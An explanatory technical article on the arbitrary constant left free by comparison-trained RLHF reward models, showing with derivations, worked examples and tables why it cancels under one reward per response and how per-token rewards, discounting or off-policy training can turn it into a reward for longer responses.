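# The arbitrary constant in preference-trained reward models and its effect on response length

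## How comparisons train a reward model and leave its level open

Reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) trains a language model on people's judgements of which of two texts is better. It first uses the judgements to train a reward model, a network that gives a text a numerical score. A reinforcement learning algorithm then adjusts the language model so that its texts score higher.

People only compare answers, so their judgements determine the difference between two scores but not their overall level. Adding a constant, such as 100, to every score would leave the fit unchanged. This constant is harmless in a ranking, but less obviously so in reinforcement learning, where the algorithm uses the scores themselves and a longer answer might offer more chances to collect reward.

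### From comparisons to a trained language model

A language model reads and writes text in tokens, which are words or parts of words. Given a prompt, it produces one token at a time, drawing each from a probability distribution that depends on everything before it. It stops when it produces the end token (called EOS, for "end of sequence", in the papers), and the tokens it has produced up to that point are the response. Length therefore depends on the same probabilities as wording, because the end token has some chance of coming next at every position, and training can raise or lower that chance.

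The textbook *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Lambert, 2026) divides the method into three steps. The standard example is InstructGPT, which Ouyang and colleagues built from OpenAI's GPT-3 (*Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback*, 2022). First, the team fine-tuned GPT-3 on about 13,000 prompts to imitate example answers, called demonstrations. Second, contractors ranked four to nine responses to each of 33,000 prompts, and the team trained a reward model on all the pairs within each ranking (six pairs from four responses, 36 from nine). Third, the fine-tuned model wrote responses to 31,000 prompts, the reward model scored them, and reinforcement learning made the high-scoring ones more probable.

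The reward model is usually a language model with a new last layer, the head, that outputs a single number at each token. It takes in the prompt and the response together, and its output at the end token is the score. The training loss does not use the outputs at the other tokens. Huang, Noukhovitch and colleagues (2024), in *The N+ Implementation Details of RLHF with PPO*, rebuilt an OpenAI pipeline for summarising Reddit posts and printed these outputs for one summary. Most were between about −4 and −7, while the output at the end token was 0.65. In every response they examined, the outputs before the end token were almost always negative.

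In the third step a response thus earns one terminal reward, paid when it is finished. The algorithm subtracts a KL penalty, a charge for moving away from the reference model, which is a frozen copy of the language model from before reinforcement learning:

total reward = r(x, y) − β · log( π(y | x) / π_ref(y | x) )

Here x is the prompt, y the response, r the reward model's score, π the probability under the model in training (the policy), π_ref the probability under the reference model, and β the weight of the penalty for moving away from the reference model. Zhao (2026) explains in *From Approximation to Emergence* that the penalty keeps the policy near the kind of text the reward model was trained on. Without it, training can collapse onto a few odd texts that the reward model wrongly scores highly.

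A score of 3 may be excellent for one prompt and poor for another, so most algorithms first subtract a baseline, an estimate of the expected reward, to get the advantage. Training then makes tokens with a positive advantage more probable and tokens with a negative advantage less probable. PPO (proximal policy optimization), the algorithm behind InstructGPT, takes its baseline from a critic, another network that predicts future reward at every token. It also limits how far probabilities can move in one update. GRPO (group relative policy optimization), which has no critic, samples several responses to the same prompt, subtracts their average score from each score, and usually divides by the standard deviation.

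### The Bradley–Terry model and its free constant

People disagree about which response is better. In the InstructGPT project the contractors agreed with one another on about 73% of comparisons. A reward model therefore predicts a probability, not a verdict, and the usual rule for doing so is the Bradley–Terry model, which dates from 1952:

P(A beats B | x) = σ( r(x, A) − r(x, B) ), with σ(z) = 1 / (1 + e^(−z))

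The logistic function σ turns any number into a probability. A gap of zero between two scores gives 50%, and a large positive gap gives nearly 100%. *Deep Reinforcement Learning from Human Preferences* (Christiano et al., 2017) compares the scores to Elo ratings in chess, where the gap between two players' ratings predicts who will win. Because the prediction depends only on the gap, game results cannot show whether the average player should be rated 1,500 or 15,000.

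Training follows directly from the formula. For a comparison in which a rater chose y_c and rejected y_r, the loss is

loss = −log σ( r(x, y_c) − r(x, y_r) )

and training adjusts the network to make the average loss over all comparisons small. The loss shrinks as the chosen response pulls ahead of the rejected one.

Suppose the chosen response scores 1.2 and the rejected one 0.2. The gap is 1.0, the predicted preference is σ(1.0), or 73%, and the loss is 0.31. Now add 100 to every score the model gives. The two responses score 101.2 and 100.2, the gap is still 1.0, the preference is still 73% and the loss is still 0.31. For any constant c,

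( r(x, y_c) + c ) − ( r(x, y_r) + c ) = r(x, y_c) − r(x, y_r)

so no amount of comparison data can favour one value of c over another. This freedom concerns the level of the scores and not their scale: doubling 1.2 and 0.2 to 2.4 and 0.4 would raise the predicted preference from 73% to 88%, which the data can contradict.

The reward's level is also arbitrary when raters compare more than two responses. In *Fine-Tuning Language Models from Human Preferences*, Ziegler and colleagues (2019) had raters pick the best of four responses, and modelled the probability of that choice as e^r for the winner divided by the sum of e^r over all four. Adding a constant c to every reward multiplies the numerator and denominator by e^c, so the probability doesn't change.

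Raters nearly always compare responses to the same prompt, so the added constant can differ from one prompt to the next. If r(x, y) is replaced by r(x, y) + b(x), where b is any function of the prompt, b(x) cancels from every such comparison just as c did. Scores for recipe requests could cluster around 5 and scores for legal questions around −3 without affecting the loss. Zhao proves this in one line and concludes that the zero level is arbitrary for each prompt separately. *Direct Preference Optimization* (Rafailov, Sharma and colleagues, 2023) treats two reward functions as equivalent if they differ only by a function of the prompt, and calls this a "well-known under-specification issue".

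*ResponseRank* (2025) restates the classical result that, for a fixed set of items, comparisons determine all scores up to one shared constant, provided that chains of wins link every item to every other. Comparing only responses to the same prompt splits the items into separate groups, one per prompt, each with its own constant b(x). Comparisons between responses to different prompts would connect these groups. *Rethinking Bradley-Terry Models in Preference-Based Reward Modeling* (Sun, Shen and Ton, 2024) studies such comparisons and finds no inherent advantage in staying within one prompt. The reward difference in a cross-prompt comparison includes b(x₁) − b(x₂), so the data provide information about that term, but one overall constant remains free.

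### What sets the level in practice

A trained reward model nevertheless outputs definite numbers, so something other than the comparisons must fix their level.

The initialisation sets the reward model's starting level. Huang and colleagues start the head with random weights, as the OpenAI summarisation work did. The loss is the same at every level, so it does not move the rewards towards any particular one. On each pair, it pushes the chosen score up and the rejected score down with equal force. If the head has a bias, a constant added to every output, the two pushes cancel exactly on that bias, and it never changes. The statistical survey *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback: A Statistical Perspective* (2026) makes the same point for a linear reward model, where changing the weight of a constant feature shifts all rewards by the same amount and leaves the likelihood unchanged.

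The other weights do move, however, and they affect many texts at once. An update that widens the gap on one pair can carry the scores of other texts up or down with it. The level drifts along the training path as a by-product. Huang and colleagues saw the scores of chosen responses fluctuate during training while loss and accuracy looked stable. They also trained each size of reward model four times with different random seeds and measured the results on held-out comparisons:

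| Reward model size (parameters) | Average score, ± standard deviation across seeds | Accuracy, ± standard deviation across seeds |
|---|---|---|
| 1 billion | 2.11 ± 0.94 | 62.8% ± 0.2 |
| 2.8 billion | 0.93 ± 2.39 | 66.9% ± 0.3 |
| 6.9 billion | 4.78 ± 1.55 | 68.9% ± 0.4 |

In the middle row, four models that predicted human choices almost equally well differed in average score by more than the typical spread of scores within one model, which was about 1.4. A free level would produce differences like these, but they are not a clean measurement of it. The team also shifted its models so that human-written summaries averaged zero, and the paper does not specify whether the averages were taken before or after that shift. If they were taken after, part of the variation reflects how far each model scored the compared summaries from the human-written ones.

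Regularisation, meaning any extra term that keeps a network's weights or outputs small, can set the level that the comparisons leave open. In *Helping or Herding?*, Eisenstein, Nagpal and colleagues (2023) needed such a term because they combined several reward models by taking, for example, the median or the lowest of their scores, which is meaningless if each model has its own b(x). They added a small multiple of ( r(x, y_c) + r(x, y_r) )² to the loss. This term is smallest when the two scores of a pair are symmetric around zero.

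Such a term is optional. TRL, a widely used open-source training library, offers it, but according to Hugging Face's *Reward Modeling* documentation, it was off by default as of April 2025. Weight decay, which pulls all weights towards zero, was also off by default. With those defaults, a reward model's level came from its random initialization and the path of its training.

### Early conventions for the zero point

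This has been known for some time. Christiano and colleagues trained agents to play Atari games and control simulated robots by asking people to compare pairs of video clips, each one to two seconds long. Their model assigned a reward to every step and summed the rewards over the clip. Both clips in a pair had the same number of steps, k, so adding a constant c to the reward at every step changed both sums by kc and left the difference between them the same. They normalised the rewards to a mean of zero and a constant standard deviation, and observed that the position of the rewards, meaning their overall level, was "underdetermined by our learning problem".

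Two years later Ziegler and colleagues normalised their reward model's scores to mean 0 and variance 1 over responses from the original language model. Ouyang and colleagues added a bias that set the average score of the contractors' demonstrations to 0, explaining that the loss doesn't change when every score shifts by the same amount.

All three conventions are sensible, but they put zero in different places. The comparisons are equally compatible with the 2019 and 2022 rules, for example. Under the 2019 rule, a typical response from the untrained policy scores 0. Under the 2022 rule, a response has to match the average human demonstration to score 0, so a policy that starts out worse than the demonstrators starts with negative scores.

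### Three quantities that bear on length

The constant enters the reward at every step with the video clips, but only once with InstructGPT, in the score of the finished response. This difference determines how the constant affects response length, so the two cases need separate names.

A response-level offset is a constant added once to the score of every response. The prompt-dependent offset b(x) is a more general form that is the same for all responses to one prompt but can differ between prompts. A per-token offset is a constant added to the reward at every token or step, so its total grows with length. The length coefficient is how much a score changes per extra token when everything else about the response stays the same.

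In this example, two responses answer the same prompt. Response A has 100 tokens and would score 1.2, and response B has 300 tokens and would score 0.2.

| What enters the reward | Total for A (100 tokens) | Total for B (300 tokens) | A minus B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing further | 1.2 | 0.2 | +1.0 |
| Response-level offset of 2 | 3.2 | 2.2 | +1.0 |
| Per-token offset of 0.01 | 2.2 | 3.2 | −1.0 |
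| Length coefficient of 0.01 | 2.2 | 3.2 | −1.0 |

The response-level offset raises both totals and leaves A ahead by the same margin. A per-token offset of just one hundredth of a point puts B ahead, because B collects it 200 more times. (With a minus sign it would favour the shorter response instead.)

The last two rows contain the same numbers but have different origins. The reward model learns a length coefficient, which may reflect raters' real preference for fuller answers or a mistaken generalisation from their choices. Because the coefficient changes the gap between a short and a long response, comparisons between responses of unequal length provide information about it. A per-token offset can come from how a designer assigns the reward, and comparisons between clips of equal length provide no information about it.

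Language models often write longer answers after RLHF, which Huang and colleagues mention as a familiar problem. One possible cause is raters' tastes. Another is the free constant, which the data do not fix. A reinforcement learning algorithm receives total rewards, not the differences between them, and the level of those totals may depend more on a random seed than on human judgement. In the usual pipeline, however, the constant enters only once per response, as in the second row of the table, so it is unclear whether it can make answers longer.

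## Theory: why the constant cancels when each response gets one reward

In the standard pipeline, the constant c cannot favour long answers over short ones. It is added once per response, whether a policy writes 50-token or 500-token responses, so raising c increases the reward of both policies equally. This argument is most of the proof, but the full version also derives the optimal policy under the training objective and shows which assumptions the cancellation depends on.

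### The policy that training aims for

For a prompt x, the aim is to maximise the expected reward minus the expected KL penalty:

J(π) = E[ r(x, y) ] − β · KL(π ‖ π_ref)

E is the average over responses drawn from the policy π. KL, the Kullback–Leibler divergence, is the average of log(π / π_ref) over the same responses. It is zero when the two distributions match and positive otherwise. The best policy has a closed form:

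π*(y | x) = π_ref(y | x) · exp( r(x, y) / β ) / Z(x)

Z(x) is the sum of π_ref(y | x) · exp( r(x, y) / β ) over all possible responses y. The formula multiplies each response's reference probability by a factor that grows with its reward, and dividing by Z(x) makes the results add up to one.

To see why this policy is the best, take logarithms and solve for the reward, which gives r = β log(π* / π_ref) + β log Z(x). Putting this into J makes the reference probabilities cancel:

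J(π) = β log Z(x) − β · KL(π ‖ π*)

The first term is the same for every policy. The second is never positive and is zero only when π equals π*. Rafailov and colleagues give the full derivation, and *Human Alignment of Large Language Models through Online Preference Optimisation* (Calandriello, Guo and colleagues, 2024) states the result in one line as a proportionality. The proof in *Power Distribution Bridges Sampling, Self-Reward RL, and Self-Distillation* (2026) also requires Z(x) to be finite. A cap on response length guarantees this, because it leaves a finite number of possible responses.

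Now add a prompt-dependent offset b(x) to the reward. Since

exp( (r(x, y) + b(x)) / β ) = exp( b(x) / β ) · exp( r(x, y) / β )

the numerator for every response gains the factor exp( b(x) / β ). Every term of Z(x) gains the same factor, so it cancels and π* stays as it was. The same holds for a single constant c.

The invariance holds even if a real network cannot represent π* exactly. For any policy, the expected value of r + b(x) is the expected value of r plus b(x). Adding b(x) therefore shifts every policy's objective by the same amount and leaves the ranking of policies unchanged, with or without a KL penalty.

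### A worked example

Suppose a prompt has two possible responses. The short one has 100 tokens, a reference probability of 0.7 and a reward of 1. The long one has 300 tokens, a reference probability of 0.3 and a reward of 2. With β = 1, their weights are

- short: 0.7 · e¹ = 1.90
- long: 0.3 · e² = 2.22

The long response gets 2.22 / (1.90 + 2.22), or about 54%. Adding 10 to both rewards changes the weights to 0.7 · e¹¹ and 0.3 · e¹². Both weights grow by the same factor, about 22,000, so the long response still gets about 54%.

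Training lengthens the answers here from an average of 160 tokens to about 208 because the long response's reward is one point higher. If both responses earned the same reward, the long one's probability would stay at 30% whatever the constant.

Doubling the rewards to 2 and 4, by contrast, would raise the long response's share to 76%. *Policy Optimization With Multiple Verifiers via Pareto Rankings* (2026) notes that only multiplying β by the same factor would undo this.

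Rafailov and colleagues also proved that among all rewards that differ only by some b(x), exactly one has the form β log(π / π_ref) for some policy π. In the example, that reward is −0.42 for the short response and 0.58 for the long one, whether the starting rewards were 1 and 2 or 11 and 12. Their method, direct preference optimization (DPO), writes the reward in this form and trains the policy directly on comparisons, so it has no free constant to set.

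### Why a constant gives no push during learning

Training approaches the best policy in small steps. In its simplest form, the algorithm samples a response and moves the network's weights in the direction ∇ log π(y | x), which makes that response more probable, by an amount proportional to its reward. The average of these moves is the policy gradient:

∇J = E[ r(x, y) · ∇ log π(y | x) ]

A constant reward c contributes c times the average of ∇ log π(y | x), and this average is zero:

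Σ π(y | x) · ∇ log π(y | x) = Σ ∇π(y | x) = ∇ Σ π(y | x) = ∇1 = 0

Probabilities add up to one, so making one response more probable makes others less probable. When responses are sampled according to their probabilities, the effects of a constant reward on the gradient therefore cancel on average. *Reinforcement Learning for LLM Post-Training* (Wang, Ramnath and colleagues, 2024) uses the same identity for the KL penalty. The policy appears inside the penalty's logarithm as well as in the sampling, which adds a term to the gradient, and that term also averages to zero.

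The identity also holds at each token. In *Score Centering Stabilizes Off-policy Reinforcement Learning*, Marek and Ryabinin (2026) consider an environment that always gives a reward of +1 and find that the expected gradient is zero after every possible partial response. The model can choose the end token at each of these points, so a constant reward does not, on average, push it toward stopping or continuing. With a terminal reward and no discounting, stopping and continuing both eventually lead to the same single reward of c.

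In the two-response example, suppose a single adjustable weight θ controls the choice, and the long response has probability σ(θ) = 0.3. Then ∇ log π is 0.7 for the long response and −0.3 for the short one. The policy equals the reference model at the start of training, so the KL penalty is zero and can be left out. A positive update to θ makes the long response more probable.

| Rewards (short, long) | Baseline | Update after a short sample | Update after a long sample | Average update | Standard deviation |
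|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1, 2 | none | −0.30 | +1.40 | +0.21 | 0.78 |
| 11, 12 | none | −3.30 | +8.40 | +0.21 | 5.36 |
| 1, 2 | 1.3 | +0.09 | +0.49 | +0.21 | 0.18 |
| 11, 12 | 11.3 | +0.09 | +0.49 | +0.21 | 0.18 |

Without a baseline, adding 10 to both rewards leaves the average update at 0.21 but makes the noise about seven times larger. Each update then pushes the policy strongly towards whichever response it sampled. Several short responses in a row would move the policy towards short answers, and the same applies to long ones. A large constant can therefore change where a particular training run ends up without changing the average update.

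### How baselines remove the constant

Subtracting a baseline from the reward is the same as adding a negative constant, so it also leaves the expected gradient unchanged. According to *The Optimal Reward Baseline for Gradient-Based Reinforcement Learning* (2013), Williams showed this in 1992 for the REINFORCE algorithm. Baselines are meant to reduce noise, and subtracting one also removes the constant from individual updates.

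Subtracting an average over several responses to the same prompt cancels the constant exactly. Suppose four responses score 1, 2, 2 and 3. The leave-one-out method compares each response with the average of the other three, so the best response has an advantage of 3 − 5/3, or 1.33. GRPO subtracts the average of all four, which gives 3 − 2 = 1. Adding 10 to every score raises both averages by 10, so neither advantage changes. GRPO also divides by the standard deviation, which the shift doesn't change. The offset b(x) cancels too, because all four responses answer the same prompt.

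Han and Hu (2026) show in *Baselines and Score Centering in Policy Gradient Estimation* that, before any division by the standard deviation, the two methods' updates differ only by a factor of (G − 1)/G for a group of G responses. Here that factor is three quarters. They also point out that the average reward is not usually the baseline that gives the least noisy updates. Longer responses tend to have larger log-probability gradients, and when they also earn higher rewards, the best baseline is above the average. In the table's example, the best baseline is 1.7, and with it both samples give an update of exactly 0.21.

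Subtracting an average over a batch of different prompts removes c but not the differences in b(x). In the earlier example of recipe requests (rewards around 5) and legal questions (around −3), subtracting the shared average of 1 leaves nearly every recipe answer with a positive advantage and nearly every legal answer with a negative one. The effects of these offsets on the gradient still cancel in expectation, but they add noise.

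PPO's critic has to learn the constant. Once its predictions are c higher at every token, the advantages return to their previous values. Until then, the cancellation can be imperfect. PPO usually computes advantages with generalised advantage estimation, which blends the final reward with the critic's later predictions. If the critic has not fully learned the constant, the leftover error is typically larger near the end token than at the start of the response.

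### Choosing among finished responses

Some systems use a reward model without further training. In best-of-n sampling, a language model writes n responses to a prompt and the system returns the one with the highest score. *Optimal Stopping vs Best-of-N for Inference Time Optimization* (Kalayci, Raman and Dughmi, 2025) describes this as a simple and widely studied approach. Adding b(x) to all n scores cannot change which is highest. With the two responses above and n = 4, the system returns the long one unless all four samples are short, so 76% of its answers are long both before and after adding 10.

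Adding a constant to every reward can change response length when the system uses a fixed threshold, even if each response gets only one score. Suppose the system accepts any response that scores above 1.5. With rewards of 1 and 2, it accepts only the long response, so accepted responses average 300 tokens. Adding 10 to both rewards puts both above the threshold, so the system accepts both responses and the average falls to 160.

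A threshold of 0 applied across prompts would pass most of those recipe answers and reject most of the legal ones, whatever their quality. If legal answers are typically longer, the accepted answers would be shorter on average than the full set. Kalayci and colleagues found that median rewards varied widely across 100 prompts scored by the same model. They replaced the fixed threshold with a high percentile of each prompt's scores, which shifts with b(x). *The Hitchhiker's Guide to System 1 Models* (2026) recommends calibrating such scores in a separate step before using them to route requests or block unsafe answers.

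### What the cancellation assumes

The results for training depend on several conditions, and real systems often fail to meet at least one. The first three conditions in the table affect both the best policy and learning, and the rest affect only learning.

| Assumption | Why the argument needs it | Common departure |
|---|---|---|
| One payment per response | Short and long responses collect c equally often | Rewards at every token or reasoning step |
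| No discounting | c is worth the same at token 100 and token 300 | A discount factor below 1 |
| No fixed scores from outside the reward model | c reaches every response | A set penalty for responses cut off at the length limit |
| No length-dependent weighting of the loss | The log-probability gradients keep the weights that make them average to zero | Dividing each response's loss by its number of tokens |
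| Exact expectations | Opposing pushes cancel completely | Small batches or an inaccurate critic |
| Samples from the policy in training | Each response turns up as often as its current probability dictates | Reused batches, or separate software for generating text |

The proof also holds only if every response ends. Han and Hu state this assumption explicitly and note that practitioners enforce it with a maximum length. *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* reports that RLHF for language models normally does not use discounting. The book also says that dividing by the number of tokens is a common implementation practice but is not part of the formal derivation.

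The last row of the table applies to ordinary training as well as unusual setups. PPO and GRPO often take several steps on one batch, and after the first step the policy differs slightly from the one that wrote the responses. Large systems also tend to generate text with one program and compute gradients with another, and the two assign slightly different probabilities to the same text. Weighting each response by the ratio of its new probability to its old one restores the zero average. These ratios can become extreme for long responses, so practitioners clip them. Han and Hu prove that the expected update then depends on the constant.

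Marek and Ryabinin call the resulting error "drift". It is proportional to the average reward and pulls the model in training towards the copy that generated the text. A positive constant pulls towards longer answers if that copy tends to stop later, and towards shorter ones if it tends to stop sooner. The constant sets the strength and sign of the pull, but its effect on length depends on the mismatch. To test training stability rather than length, they slightly altered the weights of the generating copy while training a 1.7-billion-parameter model on a number puzzle. Training was least stable with rewards of 1 for success and 0 for failure, and most stable with rewards centred within each group.

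The constant matters even more when the model learns from a fixed set of old responses. Rewards of 1 and 0 then train the model to imitate the successful responses, while rewards of 0 and −1 only push down the probability of failures. That push can continue indefinitely because a log-probability has no lower limit. *Anatomy of Off-Policy Policy Gradient* (Cao, Yuan and Xie, 2026) shows that with old data, a KL penalty and no probability ratios, training can settle at the best policy only if the baseline equals β log Z(x) in the notation above. Shifting the baseline from that value by a constant changes what the model learns. In the paper's analysis, a suitable shift makes training more cautious about responses that the data rarely cover.

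Subtracting the group's average score still works in all these cases because it removes c before any clipping or reuse of old data. Marek and Ryabinin found that some drift remains after this step, but its size no longer depends on c.

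## Theory: a constant paid at every token is a payment for length

In the standard pipeline, the constant cancels because every response's reward includes it once. Some systems instead reward every token, sentence or reasoning step and train the policy on the sum. With per-token rewards, the sum includes the constant 300 times for a 300-token response and 100 times for a 100-token response, so the constant can change which response has the higher total reward.

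### How the payments add up

Let r₁, r₂, …, r_T be the rewards at the T tokens of a response, and let R be their sum. A per-token offset c changes the sum to

(r₁ + c) + (r₂ + c) + … + (r_T + c) = R + cT

Suppose a 100-token response has a total reward of 5 and a 300-token response to the same prompt has a total reward of 3. Adding a constant c to the reward at every token gives the longer response 200c more than the shorter one, so the longer response scores higher once c exceeds 0.01. A negative c favours shorter responses. At c = −0.01, the shorter response leads by 4 instead of 2, and a 300-token response that would have beaten it by 1 without the constant loses by 1.

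The offset adds c · E[T] to a policy's expected reward, where E[T] is the average response length. This adds c · ∇E[T] to the policy gradient, so a positive c pushes the policy towards longer responses on average. Subtracting a group average doesn't remove this push. If the two responses above form a group, the offset adds 200c to their average reward, and subtracting that leaves −100c for the short response and +100c for the long one. PPO's critic doesn't remove the push either. When c is positive, the critic learns to predict the offsets from future tokens, and ending the response forfeits them, which lowers the advantage of the end token.

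The KL penalty restrains the effect, but not always enough. In the formula for the best policy, the offset multiplies each response's weight by exp( cT / β ). This factor depends on the response, so it does not cancel. Take a reference model that ends its response with a 1% chance at every token, and suppose all responses are equally good. Its responses average 100 tokens, and under the best policy the average becomes 1 / (1 − 0.99 · e^(c/β)):

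| c / β | Average length under the best policy |
|---|---|
| −0.005 | 67 tokens |
| 0 | 100 tokens |
| 0.005 | 199 tokens |
| 0.009 | 953 tokens |
| 0.0101 or more | grows until it reaches the length limit |

Each extra token multiplies a response's weight by e^(c/β) but makes the response 1% less likely under the reference model. Once the first effect outweighs the second, only the length limit stops the growth. With β = 0.1, this happens at a c of about 0.001. Padding usually makes a real response worse, which restrains growth, but this small model leaves that out.

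The offset favours length only because rewards stop when the response ends, which amounts to a reward of zero at every later step. *Discriminator-Actor-Critic* (Kostrikov, Agrawal and colleagues, 2018) described the consequences for adversarial imitation learning, in which an agent learns to copy an expert and a network called the discriminator scores how expert-like each step looks. One common formula turns the discriminator's output into rewards that are always positive, which gives the agent a bonus for continuing. Another makes the rewards always negative, which pushes the agent to finish early. Both effects occur regardless of what the discriminator has learned about the task.

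Their example has an expert who moves from state 1 to state 2 and then to a goal. An agent could go back from state 2 to state 1 once before finishing, taking four steps rather than two. With positive rewards and a discount factor of 0.99, this detour earns less than the expert's route only if the reward for the step from 1 to 2 is below about 2% of the reward for reaching the goal. With an ideally trained discriminator, it is about 63%, so the detour earns more. *DERAIL* (2020), a set of diagnostic tasks, warns that such a bias can also make an algorithm look good, because an agent that always stops early will excel on tasks where stopping early is right.

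### Why equal-length comparisons cannot reveal the constant

*Models of human preference for learning reward functions* (Knox, Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues, 2022) showed that the usual comparisons contain no information about c, so a designer can't use them to choose it. The paper studied comparisons between segments, short stretches of an agent's behaviour, with the same number of steps in both segments of a pair. The usual model compares the sums of the rewards, so c cancels, as it did with Christiano and colleagues' video clips.

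Not knowing the offset does not matter if all episodes from a given state last equally long, because the offset adds the same amount to each and the best policy stays the same. In a task with a variable horizon, the offset can change the best policy. Knox and colleagues therefore conclude that the sum-of-rewards model is not identifiable in such tasks. Even unlimited comparisons generated by the model would not suffice to recover a reward function with the right best policies, because the comparisons do not measure the offset.

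Their example is a grid in which an agent loses 1 point per step until it reaches a goal. A five-step route scores −5 and a 50-step route scores −50, so the agent should reach the goal quickly. Adding 2 to every reward changes the reward per step from −1 to +1. The routes now score 5 and 50, and an agent that never reaches the goal collects points without limit. The best policy is now to avoid the goal, yet both reward functions fit the comparisons equally well.

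Knox and colleagues propose that people judge segments by regret instead, meaning how far the behaviour falls short of the best possible. Write V*(s) for the most an agent can still earn from state s. When actions have certain outcomes,

regret = V*(start) − ( sum of rewards in the segment + V*(end) )

Suppose the agent is five steps from the goal and each step has a reward of −1. Two steps towards the goal have a regret of −5 − (−2 − 3) = 0. Two steps away from it have a regret of −5 − (−2 − 7) = 4. The sum of rewards is −2 in both cases, so the usual model predicts indifference, while the regret model predicts a preference for approaching the goal.

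Regret changes with the offset because V* does. If every step gives a reward of +1, reaching the goal forfeits all later rewards, and a segment that ends there goes from zero regret to high regret. The predicted preferences change along with the best policy, so the comparisons can rule out the wrong constant. Knox and colleagues prove that the regret model is identifiable in general. The proof assumes that preferences follow regret, which requires people to recognise good decisions. They concede that this is less likely where raters lack expertise.

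In *Learning Optimal Advantage from Preferences and Mistaking It for Reward*, a follow-up to their earlier work, Knox, Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues (2023) examine what happens if people judge by regret but designers fit the sum-of-rewards model anyway. They show that the fitted function then approximates the optimal advantage, which is how much worse an action is than the best one available. The optimal advantage is 0 for the best action in any state and negative for all others. An agent that receives these numbers as rewards gains nothing by prolonging an episode, so the best policies remain the best despite the designers' mistake.

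This result establishes where zero belongs, but a fitted function can miss it. If the best action in some states scores slightly above 0, the agent gains reward by repeating it, and the damage depends on how much reward it can collect by going round a loop. An offset shared by all steps is an error of this kind, and equal-length comparisons cannot correct it. A language model never returns to an earlier state, because each token makes the text longer, but it could collect reward in a similar way by adding harmless filler.

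The designer chooses what counts as a step. The 2022 paper notes that in the best-known uses of RLHF for language models the segment length is 1, because the whole response counts as a single action and receives c once. If each turn in a conversation were a step, summing the scores over turns would make c a reward for longer conversations. According to the 2023 paper, the usual pipelines treat each turn separately even in multi-turn systems such as ChatGPT, which effectively sets the discount factor to 0. The constant then cannot accumulate across turns.

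### Comparing whole responses of different lengths

Raters of language models usually compare complete responses, which rarely have the same number of tokens. If a model assigns a reward to every token and scores a response by the sum, the offset remains in the prediction:

P(A beats B) = σ( R_A − R_B + c · (T_A − T_B) )

The comparisons now contain information about c. Suppose that when two responses are equally good but one is 200 tokens longer, the longer one wins 60% of the time. The model fits this best when σ(200c) = 0.6. Solving for c gives ln(0.6 / 0.4) / 200, or about 0.002 per token.

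The constant is then no longer arbitrary, but it now reflects the raters' preference for length. In the fitted model, the per-token offset and the length coefficient are the same number. Rewarding length is desirable if longer answers are more useful, but it is a bias if raters mistake length for effort. Either way, the per-token reward continues beyond the lengths that raters saw. The same 0.002 per token implies that a response 2,000 tokens longer would win 98% of the time. In the small model with the 1% chance of stopping, a c of 0.002 and a β of 0.1 give a ratio of 0.02, which is far enough above the threshold that optimising a policy for this mild preference pushes responses to the length limit.

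A model could still add any amount a to every token's reward and subtract aT at the end token, which leaves the total for a response of T tokens unchanged. It could also add a prompt-dependent offset b(x) once per response. Neither change affects how the total depends on length.

Other models score a response by the average of its token rewards. *Preference-grounded Token-level Guidance for Language Model Fine-tuning* (2023) gives the reason with two sequences of 5 and 15 tokens in which every token earns 1. Their sums are 5 and 15, so the longer one wins on length alone, while their averages are equal. Averaging also hides the offset, however, because

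(R_A + cT_A) / T_A − (R_B + cT_B) / T_B = R_A / T_A − R_B / T_B

The comparisons again contain no information about c. This is harmless if every later stage also uses averages, but not if reinforcement learning sums the rewards. In the earlier example, the 100-token response earns 5, an average of 0.05 per token, and the 300-token response earns 3, an average of 0.01. Adding 0.02 to every token's reward leaves the gap between the averages at 0.04, so the model fits the comparisons equally well. But the sums change from 5 and 3 to 7 and 9, which reverses the order of the two responses.

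| What raters compare | How the model scores it | What the comparisons determine about c | Effect of c when training sums the rewards |
|---|---|---|---|
| Segments of equal length | Sum over steps | Nothing | An arbitrary payment for length |
| Whole responses of unequal length | Sum over tokens | A value that includes the raters' taste for length | A payment that reflects this taste |
| Whole responses of unequal length | Average over tokens | Nothing | An arbitrary payment for length |
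| Whole responses of unequal length | One score at the end token | Nothing | None, because each response collects c once |

In *Segmenting Text and Learning Their Rewards for Improved RLHF in Language Model*, Yin, Yang and colleagues (2025) combine an average with a sum in this way. Their reward model scores short phrases, and a new phrase begins wherever the language model's prediction of the next token is uncertain. They train the reward model on comparisons using the average of the phrase rewards, because the better responses in the data seemed to have better phrases on average. They then use PPO to maximise the sum of the phrase rewards.

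On its own, this mismatch would turn the free constant into a reward for extra phrases. But Yin and colleagues also normalise the rewards before PPO. From each phrase's reward they subtract the typical reward for phrases at the same relative position in a calibration set, then divide by the standard deviation at that position. Adding c to every reward also raises the typical reward by c, so the constant cancels. A reward of zero now means that a phrase matches the typical reward in the calibration set. If the policy's phrases become typically better than those in the set, each additional phrase earns a positive reward, and the policy can increase its total reward by writing more of them.

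### Three remedies and why they work

One remedy is to keep paying after the response ends. Let H be a fixed number of steps, such as the maximum response length, and let every response collect c at all H steps, whether or not it has finished:

R + cT + c · (H − T) = R + cH

The total no longer depends on T. With c = 0.02 and H = 300, the two responses above earn 5 + 6 = 11 and 3 + 6 = 9, so the short one again scores higher. Christiano and colleagues made their tasks last a fixed number of steps. Knox and colleagues (2022) say this is common practice, but they know of nobody who has justified it as a way to handle the free constant.

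Kostrikov and colleagues use a more flexible version. They add an input that marks the episode as finished, and the discriminator learns a reward for that state from the expert's and the agent's episodes. If the reward for being finished is s per step, an extra step is worth taking only if its reward is more than s. Adding c to every reward, including s, leaves that comparison unchanged. Because they discount future rewards by a factor of γ per step, the rewards after the end have a finite sum, γs / (1 − γ), which is 99s when γ = 0.99. Using this formula directly made training much less stable than letting the algorithm learn the value step by step.

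Another remedy is to make the comparisons depend on the constant, c. During reward model training, Knox and colleagues set the reward to zero for all steps after an episode ends, and they include segments that end early. Suppose raters compare two segments of three steps, and one episode finishes after its first step. The unfinished segment collects c three times and the finished one only once, because the reward for its other two steps is fixed at zero. The difference between the sums now contains 2c, so the raters' choices provide information about c.

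Assigning zero reward after an episode ends causes the bias in imitation learning but removes it here, because the methods introduce the zero at different stages. The imitation algorithms apply it only when they train the policy, after the discriminator's reward level has been set. Knox and colleagues apply it during reward learning, so the model must learn every other reward relative to zero. In their gridworld experiments, the sum-of-rewards model performed far worse without segments that ended early.

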